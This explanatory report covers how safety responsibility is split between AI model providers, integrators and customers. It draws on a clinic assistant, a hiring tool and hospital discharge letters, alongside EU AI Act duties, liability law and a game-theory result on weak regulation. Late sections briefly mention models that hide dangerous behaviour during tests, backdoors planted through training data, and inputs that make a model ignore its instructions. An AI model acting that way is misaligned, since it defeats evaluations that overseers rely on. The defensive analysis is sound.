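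Real errors may partly cancel, but Hopkins and colleagues prove that the expected squared error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, they compared the combined explanations with those of someone who could examine the whole system. The two sets of explanations diverged more as chains grew longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would have had to change more to get accepted than one who followed the whole-system explanation.

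They suggest that their result should make people careful about passing any kind of information along a chain. The proof does not cover every kind, because a company can forward a test report unchanged. It does apply to a safety argument in which each company estimates its own effect and multiplies it by its supplier's estimate, as the clinic's suppliers do with their error rates.

Companies also have to want the information. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers. Many did not think they had the power or the responsibility to address the questions in responsible AI guidelines. In a summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, Widder and Nafus blame modular design, which lets engineers use a component without knowing how it works inside. This makes large systems manageable, but engineers then find it harder to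 know whether the data behind a component was biased or how somebody will use the result.

Modular safety cases rely on the same separation. The interviews suggest that an engineer who could notice a problem at the boundary between two companies may not think to look for it, but they can't show how often this attitude leads to accidents.

### Failures that every company's tests could miss

The clinic's three parties could each test their own part carefully and still miss the following failures:

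| Failure | Provider tests | Integrator tests | Clinic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning makes the assistant willing to suggest dangerous doses | The model before fine-tuning | Medical knowledge and general refusals | Routine messages |
| An update makes the assistant misread an abbreviation in the clinic's records | Average performance | The previous version | The previous version |
| The clinic's instruction to keep answers short makes the assistant drop warnings that the integrator's prompt requires | The model without either instruction | Its own prompt | Whether answers are short |
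| The assistant and the filter share a gap in medical knowledge | The model without the filter | The filter, with planted errors | The nurses, with planted errors |

Testing the assembled product would catch many of these failures. The testers would need the final model, everyone's instructions and realistic messages, including some about doses, and would have to repeat the test after every update. Neumann and Singh accept that such tests can reveal a failure, but warn that they often can't show which interaction caused it. The clinic could still stop using the assistant while the companies looked for the cause.

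Rare failures are harder to catch. If the misread abbreviation appears in one message out of 5,000, a test with 1,500 messages has about a 26 per cent chance of including it at all. A gap in medical knowledge that the assistant and the filter share is even harder to catch, because planted errors may not resemble the ones the model makes. The integrator would have to collect real errors by the assistant and see how many the filter stops. If it uses the same provider's model to find those errors, it may miss the ones the filter misses.

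## What does AI law ask of each company, and can it backfire?

The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to the model provider, the integrator and the customer, which it calls the deployer. Most of the duties for products apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, education and credit assessment. Suppose a software firm uses another company's language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a bank uses the tool to draw up shortlists.

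### Duties by role

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the model provider to keep two sets of documents, one that regulators can request and one for companies that build on the model. The second must give those companies "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If it releases the model and its weights under an open licence, it can skip both sets of documents, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely through the supply chain.

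Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These duties concern harm on the scale of the EU market, so they do not require the provider to show that one firm's hiring tool is fair.

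That job belongs to the integrator, here the software firm, which the Act calls the provider of the high-risk system. The firm must manage the tool's risks, check its data, document how it works, keep records, write instructions for users, make human oversight possible, and make sure the tool is accurate and secure. Before selling the tool, the firm must carry out a conformity assessment, which it may do itself for hiring tools. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

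The bank is the deployer, so Article 26 requires it to follow the firm's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants and affected staff that it is using AI. If the bank has reason to think the tool is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the firm and the authorities. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by a practitioner who advises such organisations, reports that many of them assume these duties are "the vendor's job".

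The high-risk duties are not yet in force. EU lawmakers postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The current timetable is:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for the most advanced models |
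| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The model provider already has duties under these rules, but the software firm and the bank will have none for another year. The clinic's assistant would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment, in which case its integrator would have until August 2028 to comply.

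### How a customer can become the provider

Under Article 25, a company takes over all the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A company could easily do the last of these by accident. If the bank used a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, according to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026). Similarly, British construction law makes clients do the coordinator's job themselves if they fail to appoint one.

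The chatbot's original provider would then have to help the bank comply. Since the July amendment, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". RobotCorp needed much the same information from Google. But the original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

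Article 25 also covers ordinary suppliers. The software firm and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The Commission's AI Office may publish template terms for these agreements, but had not done so by November 2026.

Longer supply chains make this harder. Suppose the firm builds its tool on a chatbot from a second company, which uses a third company's model. The firm may have no contract with the model's provider, or may not even know who it is. Schnurr reads the Act's wording as pointing towards a direct agreement between the firm and the model's provider, but thinks that information should pass from company to company along existing contracts. This is more practical, though each company may leave out or distort some of the information.

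Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the integrator about the high-risk system, and would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. Otherwise, Schnurr argues, suppliers might receive many vague requests and refuse to serve fields such as medicine. But under these proposals, the model's provider in the example would owe the firm nothing under this rule. The chatbot company would have to pass on whatever its contract with the provider entitled it to, and Schnurr acknowledges that the Act contains little about that. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from narrower duties, supported the research project behind the paper, although Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions.

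### What regulators can see and integrators cannot

Two lists in the Act set the minimum contents of the model provider's documents. Annex XI is for regulators and Annex XII is for integrators:

| Information about the model | On the regulators' list | On the integrators' list |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and size | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data | Yes | Yes |
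| Amount of data, and methods for detecting bias in it | Yes | No |
| Main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the model optimises for | Yes | No |
| Detailed test results and attempts to make the model misbehave | For systemic-risk models | No |
| How the model works with outside software, and the maximum length of inputs | No | Yes |

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines what this means for a company that builds a hiring tool on another company's model. Working with staff at a bank, the researchers turned the Act's requirements into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions. One question is which details of an applicant's CV the builder assumes will predict job performance. Others are whether the builder can see the whole calculation behind a score, including the steps inside other companies' components,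 and what could go wrong if one of those companies has a fault.

If the model is closed, the builder can answer only part of this. For example, it can remove a university's name from test CVs and see whether the scores change. If they do, the builder still does not know why, or whether the next version of the model will do the same. The provider may have the explanation in its file for regulators, under design choices or checks for bias. If the model were open, the builder could also examine its internal calculations.

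The last row of the table shows that the integrators' list is not quite a strict subset of the regulators' list, although Punzi and colleagues call it one. They are right that the integrators' list leaves out most of what would explain the model's behaviour. They also point out that the EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers largely keeps to the same two lists. Their evidence is a close reading of the law and a simplified example, and nobody has yet tested the checklist on a working hiring system.

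An integrator may have a right to more than the list. Article 53 separately requires the provider's documents to give integrators a good understanding of the model and enable them to comply with the Act. A provider that knew its model undervalued foreign degrees would struggle to argue that a hiring firm could understand the model's limitations without being told. But the same article protects trade secrets, so the provider could still dispute how much detail it must give.

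Since July 2026, integrators have been able to use the European Commission's complaints channel to report a model provider they think has broken Articles 53 to 55. They have to give their name and explain the alleged breach, which may deter small firms that depend on the provider. The channel does not cover a supplier's refusal to sign the written agreement that Article 25 requires.

The clinic's integrator would not find the figure it needs, such as an error rate of 1 in 50 on messages like the clinic's, even in the regulators' full file. Both lists require descriptions of the model rather than the kind of claim that a component safety case would contain.

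### Who pays after an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with harm after it has happened. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. EU countries must put it into national law by that date.

A patient in the EU who is injured after following the assistant's wrong advice about a dose could claim against the integrator as the maker of a defective product. If a defect in the model made the assistant defective, the patient could also claim against the model provider as the maker of a component. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either company, which can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. A contract between the two companies cannot reduce what they owe the patient.

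The model provider has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the assistant or in the integrator's instructions to the provider. For example, the integrator might have told the model to keep its answers short, which led it to drop a warning. The two companies would probably dispute this. A court can order them to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and can presume the product was defective if they refuse. An injured patient's lawyer might therefore obtain documents that the integrator never saw when it built the assistant.

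The directive mainly covers death, injury, property damage and loss of private data, so an applicant whom the bank's tool unfairly rejected could not claim under it. It provides for claims against manufacturers and certain sellers, so a claim against the clinic for careless checking would normally depend on national law.

Two California laws apply to companies at opposite ends of the chain. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, a threshold far above the harm from a single wrong dose. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

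The other law, AB 3030, has applied to clinics and other healthcare providers since January 2025. If they use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, they must say so and explain how to reach a human. They are exempt if a licensed or certified professional reads and reviews the message first, so a clinic whose nurses checked every draft would not need the notice. The exemption doesn't require evidence that this review works, but the clinic's safety case does. Neither law gives the integrator any duties.

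### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

It may seem sensible to regulate only the company that builds the final product, since it knows what the product is for. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how this can reduce safety. Their model has a regulator, a model provider and an integrator, who act in a fixed order:

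1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The provider chooses how safe to make the model, starting from zero.
4. The integrator can make the product safer still, but cannot reduce its safety.
5. The companies sell the product and share the revenue.

If either company walks away, both get nothing. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. Let *g* be the level the provider reaches and *s* the final level. Revenue equals *s*, the provider's costs are *g*², and the integrator's costs are (*s* − *g*)². Squaring means that each further improvement costs more than the last. If the companies share revenue equally, their profits are:

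- Provider: *s*/2 − *g*²
- Integrator: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)²

Without regulation, the integrator does best by adding 0.25 to whatever safety the provider delivers, because up to that point each extra bit of safety earns it more than it costs. The same is true for the provider, so it also contributes 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company makes 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the integrator to reach at least 0.4, a level the product already exceeds. The provider can then do nothing and leave the integrator to reach 0.4 alone. The integrator would receive 0.2 in revenue and spend 0.16, so it would still make a small profit and stay in business. The provider would receive 0.2 and spend nothing, which is better than its earlier profit of 0.1875. It therefore stops investing, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

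The same formulas give these results for other rules:

| Rule | Provider's level | Final safety | Provider's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Integrator must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and integrator 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an equal revenue split, a floor on the integrator alone backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.5, slightly below what companies already achieve. Below 0.375, the provider would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. A floor of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety, because the product has to be at least as safe as before. If the provider received only 20 per cent of revenue, the floor would backfire only between 0.45 and 0.5.

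Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor of this kind exists whenever both companies receive part of the revenue and costs have this squared form. They expect the same for costs that rise more steeply. In their own example, the companies also renegotiate the split after the regulator announces a floor of 0.49. Safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, but the provider ends up with all the profit.

The remedy is to set a floor for both companies. Even a modest floor of 0.25 for the provider, alongside the integrator's 0.4, would bring final safety back to 0.5. The stricter pair in the last row doubles safety and leaves both companies better off than with no rules. The companies would not choose those levels without regulation, because if the provider raised its own level to 0.5, the integrator would still add only 0.25 and the provider would make just 0.125, as in the third row. With regulation,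 each company can count on the other to do its part, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for it.

Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which companies could invest in performance as well as safety. Weak floors aimed mainly at the integrator again backfired. The rules that benefited both companies placed roughly equal demands on each.

### Would it happen in practice?

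Laufer and colleagues show mathematically that this result is possible, but they have no data on real companies. The result depends first on customers recognising safety and paying for it. If they could not tell a safe model from an unsafe one, a provider might invest nothing in safety even without regulation, and a weak floor could not reduce that investment further.

The model also assumes that the integrator can replace the provider's work. An integrator can add filters and human checks, but it may be unable to correct an AI model that is badly wrong about medicines. If the integrator could not make up for the provider's neglect, the provider would have to do the work itself or lose the sale.

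The EU's rules for hiring tools partly resemble the risky arrangement. From December 2027, the integrator will have to make the tool appropriately accurate, while the model provider will mainly have to supply documents. But a large provider sells the same model for many purposes, most of which are not high-risk. A weak standard for hiring firms would be unlikely to lead the provider to make the whole model less safe, since it would lose revenue from its other customers. The danger is greater for a specialised model whose buyers all face the same rule.

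A commercial contract could also prevent the problem. In the example, the floor of 0.4 reduces the integrator's profit by 0.1475 and raises the provider's by only 0.0125. The integrator could offer the provider 0.05 to keep its contribution at 0.25. The provider would then make 0.2375 and the integrator 0.1375, both more than under the floor alone, and final safety would return to 0.5. But the integrator would need a way to check that the provider had done the work. A promise of "a safe model" would be useless without an agreed test, and the integrators' list in the Act does not include test results.

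Liability that depends only on the safety of the final product helps, but a floor can still backfire. Suppose the provider also had to pay 0.2 for each unit by which final safety fell short of 1. Without a floor, it would invest more, and safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. A floor of 0.4 for the integrator would no longer change anything, but a floor of 0.45 would now backfire. The provider could again save money by leaving the work to the integrator, and safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.45.

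Making the provider liable for its own part works more like a minimum requirement for the provider. The Product Liability Directive comes close to this by making a component's maker liable for a defective component. Its effect will depend on whether courts can tell a defective model from a badly designed product.

The model also assumes that the regulator enforces every floor perfectly. If AI regulators pursued model providers as rarely as HSE prosecutes designers, a law binding both layers could give the provider much the same incentives as a law binding only the integrator.

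## Who should own which claim about an AI system?

The EU's AI Act divides duties among companies, but it leaves open who has to prove each figure in a safety case. In a larger example than the clinic, a hospital wants an AI tool to draft its discharge letters, which tell patients and their family doctors what happened in hospital and which medicines to take next. The hospital sends 500,000 a year. An integrator has built the tool on a provider's language model. The tool reads the patient's record and writes a draft, a filter sends back drafts that seem to contain errors, and a clinician corrects and approves the rest.

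The top-level claim is that at most 10 letters a year leave the hospital with a harmful error, meaning one that could injure the patient if somebody acted on it. The argument has three steps:

1. At most 1 draft in 1,000 contains a harmful error, which makes 500 a year.
2. The filter catches 90 per cent of those, so 50 get past it.
3. Clinicians catch 80 per cent of the 50, so 10 reach patients.

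If clinicians catch only half of the errors that get past the filter, 25 harmful letters go out each year, two and a half times the limit.

The figures are invented, but *For the record* (2026), a review of AI in clinical record-keeping, warns of the same problem. AI-drafted notes read fluently but can leave out or invent enough to change a patient's treatment. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, the model DeepSeek-R1 did a job like the filter's, detecting 89 per cent of errors in one set of reports, 83 per cent in another and 94 per cent in a third. The hospital would send out 17 harmful letters a year with a filter that caught 83 per cent of errors, and six with one that caught 94 per cent.

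There is less evidence about the clinicians. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a check of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the invention, and the least experienced left it in. Five of six is close to 80 per cent, but with one error and six doctors the true rate could be from about 36 to 99 per cent.

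The hospital's safety case might divide the claims like this:

| Claim | Owner | Evidence | Assumption of use | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model stays the same unless the provider gives 90 days' notice | Provider | Release records, and a fixed set of prompts rerun every week | The integrator requests a dated version | Any change to the model or the servers that run it |
| At most 1 draft in 1,000 contains a harmful error | Integrator | Pharmacists' grades for drafts based on the hospital's own records | The record is complete when the tool reads it | A new model, prompt, ward or record system |
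| The filter catches 90% of harmful errors | Integrator | The filter's results on real errors from earlier drafts | The hospital's list of medicines is up to date | A new model in the tool or the filter |
| Clinicians catch 80% of the errors that pass the filter | Hospital | None: the hospital tested its clinicians on unfiltered drafts | Clinicians have four minutes per letter and can see the record | A change to the model, the filter or staffing |
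| No letter goes out without a clinician's approval | Integrator | Logs, and attempts to get round the lock | Clinicians do not share logins | A new software release |
| Staff can write all the letters without AI from the next day | Hospital | A drill twice a year | Clinicians keep up the skill | A failed drill or a cut in staff |
| At most 10 harmful letters go out a year | Hospital | The calculation above, and incident reports | The hospital sends about 500,000 letters a year | Any of the events above |

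The drill is included because the hospital can switch off the tool only if its staff can manage without it. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* warns that doctors who mainly review AI notes may lose some of their skill at diagnosis and planning treatment.

Some of this evidence takes a lot of work to collect. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 draft in 1,000 contains a harmful error, the pharmacists need to check about 3,000 drafts and find no such errors, or about 4,700 and find only one. Even 4,700 drafts would contain at most about five harmful errors, far too few to test the filter. Collecting 100 would take 100,000 drafts, so the integrator needs to pool errors from several hospitals.

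### The figure nobody measured

Suppose the filter does catch 90 per cent of harmful errors, and the clinicians did catch 80 per cent in their trial. The filter would miss 50 of the 500 errors, and the clinicians, working without it, would miss 100. With both in place, there could still be anywhere from 0 to 50 harmful letters a year, because these figures don't determine how many errors both would miss.

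Multiplying the rates gives 10 only if clinicians do as well on the errors that pass the filter as on the others. They probably do worse, since a filter tends to remove the obvious errors first. For example:

| Kind of error | Drafts | Pass the filter | Clinicians catch | Reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, such as a dose ten times too high | 400 | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Subtle, such as listing a medicine the doctors have stopped | 100 | 40 | 40% | 24 |
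| All | 500 | 50 | 80% without the filter, 50% after it | 25 |

The integrator's report and the hospital's report are both correct here, but the top-level claim is still false. The integrator tested the filter and the hospital tested the clinicians, but neither tested them together, so the clinicians' catch rate after the filter is missing. A claim about that rate is an interface claim. Neumann and Singh describe a similar gap in AI evaluations generally, which cover models or finished applications but miss how the components interact.

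Medical researchers also tend to study the steps separately, sometimes for good reasons. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* evaluated a Dutch hospital's unedited AI summaries, because doctors' editing habits would have obscured the quality of the drafts. The researchers left the effect of editing to a separate study.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* tested the combination of AI drafting and editing by doctors. Doctors edited summaries drafted by either an AI or another doctor, and senior doctors compared the results. They rated the two kinds equal in overall quality but found somewhat more invented content, most of it minor, in those that began as AI drafts. The researchers consider this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead busy clinicians to make more documentation errors.

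A hospital could ask its clinicians to record every error they find. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* has the treating doctor sort errors into seven categories, including wrong facts, omissions and inventions. Such a log would show the integrator what to fix, but it can't supply the missing figure because it contains only errors the doctor noticed.

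Incident reports won't quickly show whether the claim is true either. If one in five harmful letters is reported, the hospital should expect two reports a year when the claim is true and five when 25 harmful letters are going out a year. But even if the claim is true, about one year in 20 will bring five or more reports, and if 25 letters are going out, about one year in four will bring three or fewer.

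The best test needs both the hospital and the integrator. Only about 1 draft in 10,000 contains a harmful error that passes the filter, so the hospital would need two years of letters to produce 100 of them. An integrator that serves 20 hospitals of this size could collect 100 in about five weeks, if its reviewers could find them all. The hospital could then put these drafts in its clinicians' queue, locked so that they could not be sent. If the clinicians caught 50, their true rate would probably be between 40 and 60 per cent, and the hospital would know that the argument had failed.

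### What a model update does

Suppose the provider replaces the model with a better one that makes half as many harmful errors. The remaining errors are mostly subtle.

1. The provider gives 90 days' notice and publishes better test results, which are accurate.
2. The integrator grades new drafts and finds 1 harmful error in 2,000. Its claim of at most 1 in 1,000 still holds, with room to spare.
3. The filter now catches only 70 per cent of the errors, because it was better at the obvious ones. Of 250 errors a year, 75 get past it.
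4. Clinicians see fewer mistakes than before and start to trust the drafts. They catch 40 per cent of the 75, and 45 harmful letters go out.

The better model has made the letters more dangerous. If the companies reopen a claim only when it seems to have failed, they may stop after the second step because the results so far are good. A change to the model should therefore be enough to reopen every claim that depends on it, including the hospital's claim about its clinicians. Until somebody repeats those tests, the integrator should keep using the old version or the hospital should have a second person check the letters.

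If the filter runs on the same model, the same update may change it too. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) warns that even two different models are likely to have similar limitations if they learned from the same data. The integrator can reduce this risk by using ordinary software to compare the medicines in the letter with those in the record.

### Three rules for choosing an owner

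It is easy to choose an owner for the filter's catch rate, because the integrator chose the filter, has the logs and can improve it. The error rate in the drafts is harder, because it depends on all three parties, as it did at the clinic. Three rules are plausible:

- **Control:** the owner is the party whose decisions can make the claim false.
- **Access to evidence:** the owner is the party that can find out whether the claim is true.
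- **Ability to repair:** the owner is the party that can put things right when the claim fails.

Assigning a claim to the party that controls the outcome works well for the promise that the model will not change without notice, because only the provider can break that promise. It doesn't settle who should own the claim about the error rate in the drafts.

Assigning claims by access to evidence can give a company a reason not to look for faults, since looking could make it responsible for them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a similar point about testing models for misuse. A developer that found its model useful to hackers, and couldn't prevent that use, would have to admit to releasing it knowingly. They therefore want outside organisations to lead such tests.

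Evidence is also the easiest of the three to transfer between parties. The integrator can agree by contract to send the hospital records of what its filter missed, but no contract can give the integrator control of the hospital's staffing.

Assigning claims by ability to repair resembles a principle in the economics of law, which Narayanan and Kapoor also mention, that whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply should be responsible for avoiding it. On this basis, the integrator should own the claim about the error rate in the drafts, because it can rewrite the prompt, return to an earlier version or change provider. Telling clinicians to read more carefully may always seem the cheapest repair, so a repair should count only if somebody has measured its effect. Leaving every claim to the last company in the chain could weaken the provider's reasons to invest in safety, as in Laufer and colleagues'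 model, so the provider should own some claims too.

Each claim should probably go to a party that could repair the fault. If several parties could, control should decide between them, and the others should then have to supply the evidence the owner needs. By this method the hospital owns the claim about the clinicians' catch rate, because it can give them more time, add a second check or stop using the tool. The integrator has to supply the real errors for the test. It may also highlight changed medicines in the draft, but the hospital still has to find out whether this helps.

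Each claim needs one owner, even if several organisations contribute. The owner doesn't have to do all the work, but it must say so if evidence is missing. It also needs enough expertise to judge the evidence. The main contractor at Grenfell Tower was responsible for the whole design and had the power to change it, but lacked the expertise to judge its subcontractors' work.

No one has tested these rules on a real AI product. They also leave room for argument about what counts as a reasonable repair, especially when the best one is expensive.

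### Does safety work belong with the model or with its use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks somebody into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model that writes it is never given the link. To prevent phishing, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites are better defences because they check the link or attachment.

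Similarly, a member of the hospital's staff could have the tool draft a letter for an invented patient who supposedly needs strong painkillers. The letter would read like a genuine one, so neither the model nor the filter could detect the fraud. A pharmacist could detect it by checking with the hospital that the patient exists.

The title of their essay is broader than its argument, which mainly concerns misuse. They accept that a model should refuse some requests in any setting, such as those for sexual images of children. They also set aside people relying too much on flawed medical advice, and say that studying models makes sense there. Their argument therefore only indirectly supports leaving the accuracy of discharge letters to hospitals.

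They repeated the main point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but added that they do not oppose training models to behave well, which has reduced harmful answers and can deter casual wrongdoers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that restricting the most capable models gains little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind. They prefer strengthening the places that attackers target, and name hospitals among those with weak defences.

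Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use. Choosing between them takes skill, and a blanket rule against either does not help. This view fits the hospital better than the original claim does. A model that often confuses two medicines is a problem for every hospital that uses it, and the provider may be able to correct it once for all of them.

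The disagreement is deeper over models that might act against their users. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the main protection to come from outside the model here too, for example from better cybersecurity and human control. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that control is not enough if the model's goals are unsafe. They disagree mainly about whether such controls would still work against a system much more capable than the people running the controls. If the controls would not work, customers would need a claim about the model's goals that only its provider could support, and no provider can yet prove such a claim.

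Some people who work with AI in ordinary companies argue that the organisations using it should have more safety specialists. Their best argument is that working practices change under pressure. Suppose a busy winter cuts the time clinicians have for each letter from four minutes to two, and their catch rate after the filter falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The number of harmful letters they miss then doubles from 10 to 20, although neither the model nor the tool has changed. The provider and the integrator would probably not notice.

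In 2011 American regulators told banks to have informed people challenge the mathematical models the banks relied on, including models bought from other companies. That is a precedent for placing specialists with the customer, but a hospital's specialist can't examine the inside of a closed model or see an attack on other customers. If all the specialists worked in hospitals, nobody would do those jobs.

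Integrators need expertise too, particularly if they make a model more capable. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that when a coding assistant or general agent can do much more than the model inside it, the company that built the assistant or agent is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility. Most products don't extend what AI can do like this, and a tool for writing discharge letters probably wouldn't.

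### The layers of the BIG argument

The BIG argument, which Habli and colleagues at the University of York proposed, combines both kinds of work in one safety case. The name stands for balanced, integrated and grounded: it weighs safety against other ethical concerns, connects the social and technical arguments, and builds on established safety engineering. It has four layers, which could apply to the letters like this:

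| Layer | Example of a claim | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The tool's benefits and risks fall fairly on different patients | Hospital |
| AI system | The filter and the clinicians keep harmful letters to 10 a year | Hospital, with claims from the integrator |
| Model for a specific purpose | The model, after training on discharge letters, reports medicines correctly | Integrator |
| General-purpose model | The model does not hide dangerous behaviour during tests | Provider |

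Habli and colleagues divide the argument by subject rather than by company, so one layer may contain claims with different owners. A company that writes a layer alone could leave out a claim at the boundary between its responsibilities and another company's. The diagram therefore needs a named owner for each claim as well as for each layer.

The ethics layer matters because the limit of 10 harmful letters a year is only an average. Suppose half of the harmful letters concern the 10 per cent of patients whose records are partly in another language. Those patients would face a risk of 1 in 10,000, and everyone else a risk of 1 in 90,000. The hospital could meet its overall limit while exposing one group to nine times the risk faced by everyone else.

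The layers also have to exchange information. Habli and colleagues describe an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can seriously harm the patient. The AI recommended a large change in 35 per cent of cases, while clinicians made one in 3 per cent. The researchers changed the model's inputs and retrained it with a penalty for such changes, which reduced the figure to 8 per cent.

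Here the danger came from the clinical setting but was fixed by changing the model, so a strict choice between the two would have been unhelpful. The researchers could change the model themselves, but the hospital would have to report a similar danger to the integrator, which might then have to persuade the provider to act.

Habli and colleagues conclude that context is crucial but that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any context. This suggests sorting claims by imagining the same model in a school, a bank and a hospital. If the worry is much the same in all three, the provider should own at least part of the claim. If it depends mainly on the setting, the integrator or the customer should.

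### Four hard cases

Some misuse is visible only to the provider. Suppose a gang uses stolen accounts on 40 different tools built on the same model, and asks each tool for ten forged medical letters a month. No customer sees more than ten ordinary-looking requests a month, but the provider may see 400 that share the same odd details. The provider can also cut off access to the model, so it should own the claim that it detects and stops misuse spread over many customers.

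Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They think this is much easier than getting the model to refuse the right requests, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and take time to judge them. But the provider sees only the integrator's account unless the integrator passes on a code for each user. To protect patients' privacy, a hospital may also forbid the provider to keep any text. The provider then can't support its claim that it monitors misuse, and the hospital has to accept the risk or allow limited checks, for example by an analyst who sees a letter only after software has flagged it.

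The provider of a downloadable model may have closed down or stopped supporting it. The integrator then takes over most of the provider's claims, because it runs the model, can study its weights and can train it further. The model never changes without the integrator's consent, but the integrator loses the warnings a provider might send when another customer finds a fault, and nobody watches for misuse across different hosts.

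Some claims will have no possible owner. If the maker never recorded the model's training data, nobody can now show that the data contained no deliberately planted faults. The integrator should list this claim as unsupported and build an argument that doesn't need it. For example, the lock that keeps unapproved letters from going out should be ordinary software that the model can't change. If the argument depends on the claim, the integrator needs another model.

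A small customer, such as a practice with three doctors, controls how carefully its doctors read but has nobody to test this. The integrator could build the test into its product and plant ten errors a year at each practice. Two hundred practices would then produce 2,000 results a year, enough for a good estimate of the average share of errors caught. Ten results are too few to judge any one practice, because a practice that catches eight out of ten could have a true rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent.

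The integrator should therefore ask such customers only for things they can check, such as whether a doctor opened the patient's record before approving the letter. It should also leave a larger safety margin elsewhere, perhaps by limiting the tool to patients whose medicines have not changed. If the tool is safe only when the customer does skilled work, the integrator should not sell it to a customer who can't do that work.

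In the last case, the provider keeps its evidence secret. This matters less for common errors, because the integrator can test the finished drafts without knowing how the model works. It matters more for rare failures that no practical test would find, such as a particular phrase in a patient's record that makes the model ignore its instructions. An independent assessor could examine the provider's evidence in confidence and report on one precise claim. The report would have to state what the assessor read and tested, or others might assume from a signature that the evidence had been checked, as happened with the Nimrod. If the provider also refuses an independent assessment, the integrator has to treat the claim as unsupported.

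### Who should coordinate?

Even with an owner for every claim, somebody has to notice that the hospital tested its clinicians without the filter. There are four candidates for this job:

| Coordinator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Deals with both other parties and can change the tool | Earns money only if the hospital uses the tool |
| Hospital | Can watch the tool in use and stop it | May lack expertise and has no contract with the provider |
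| Provider | Knows the model and sees faults that affect many customers | Cannot study every customer's workplace |
| Independent body | Does not profit from the sale and may see confidential evidence | Cannot change the tool or the hospital's staffing |

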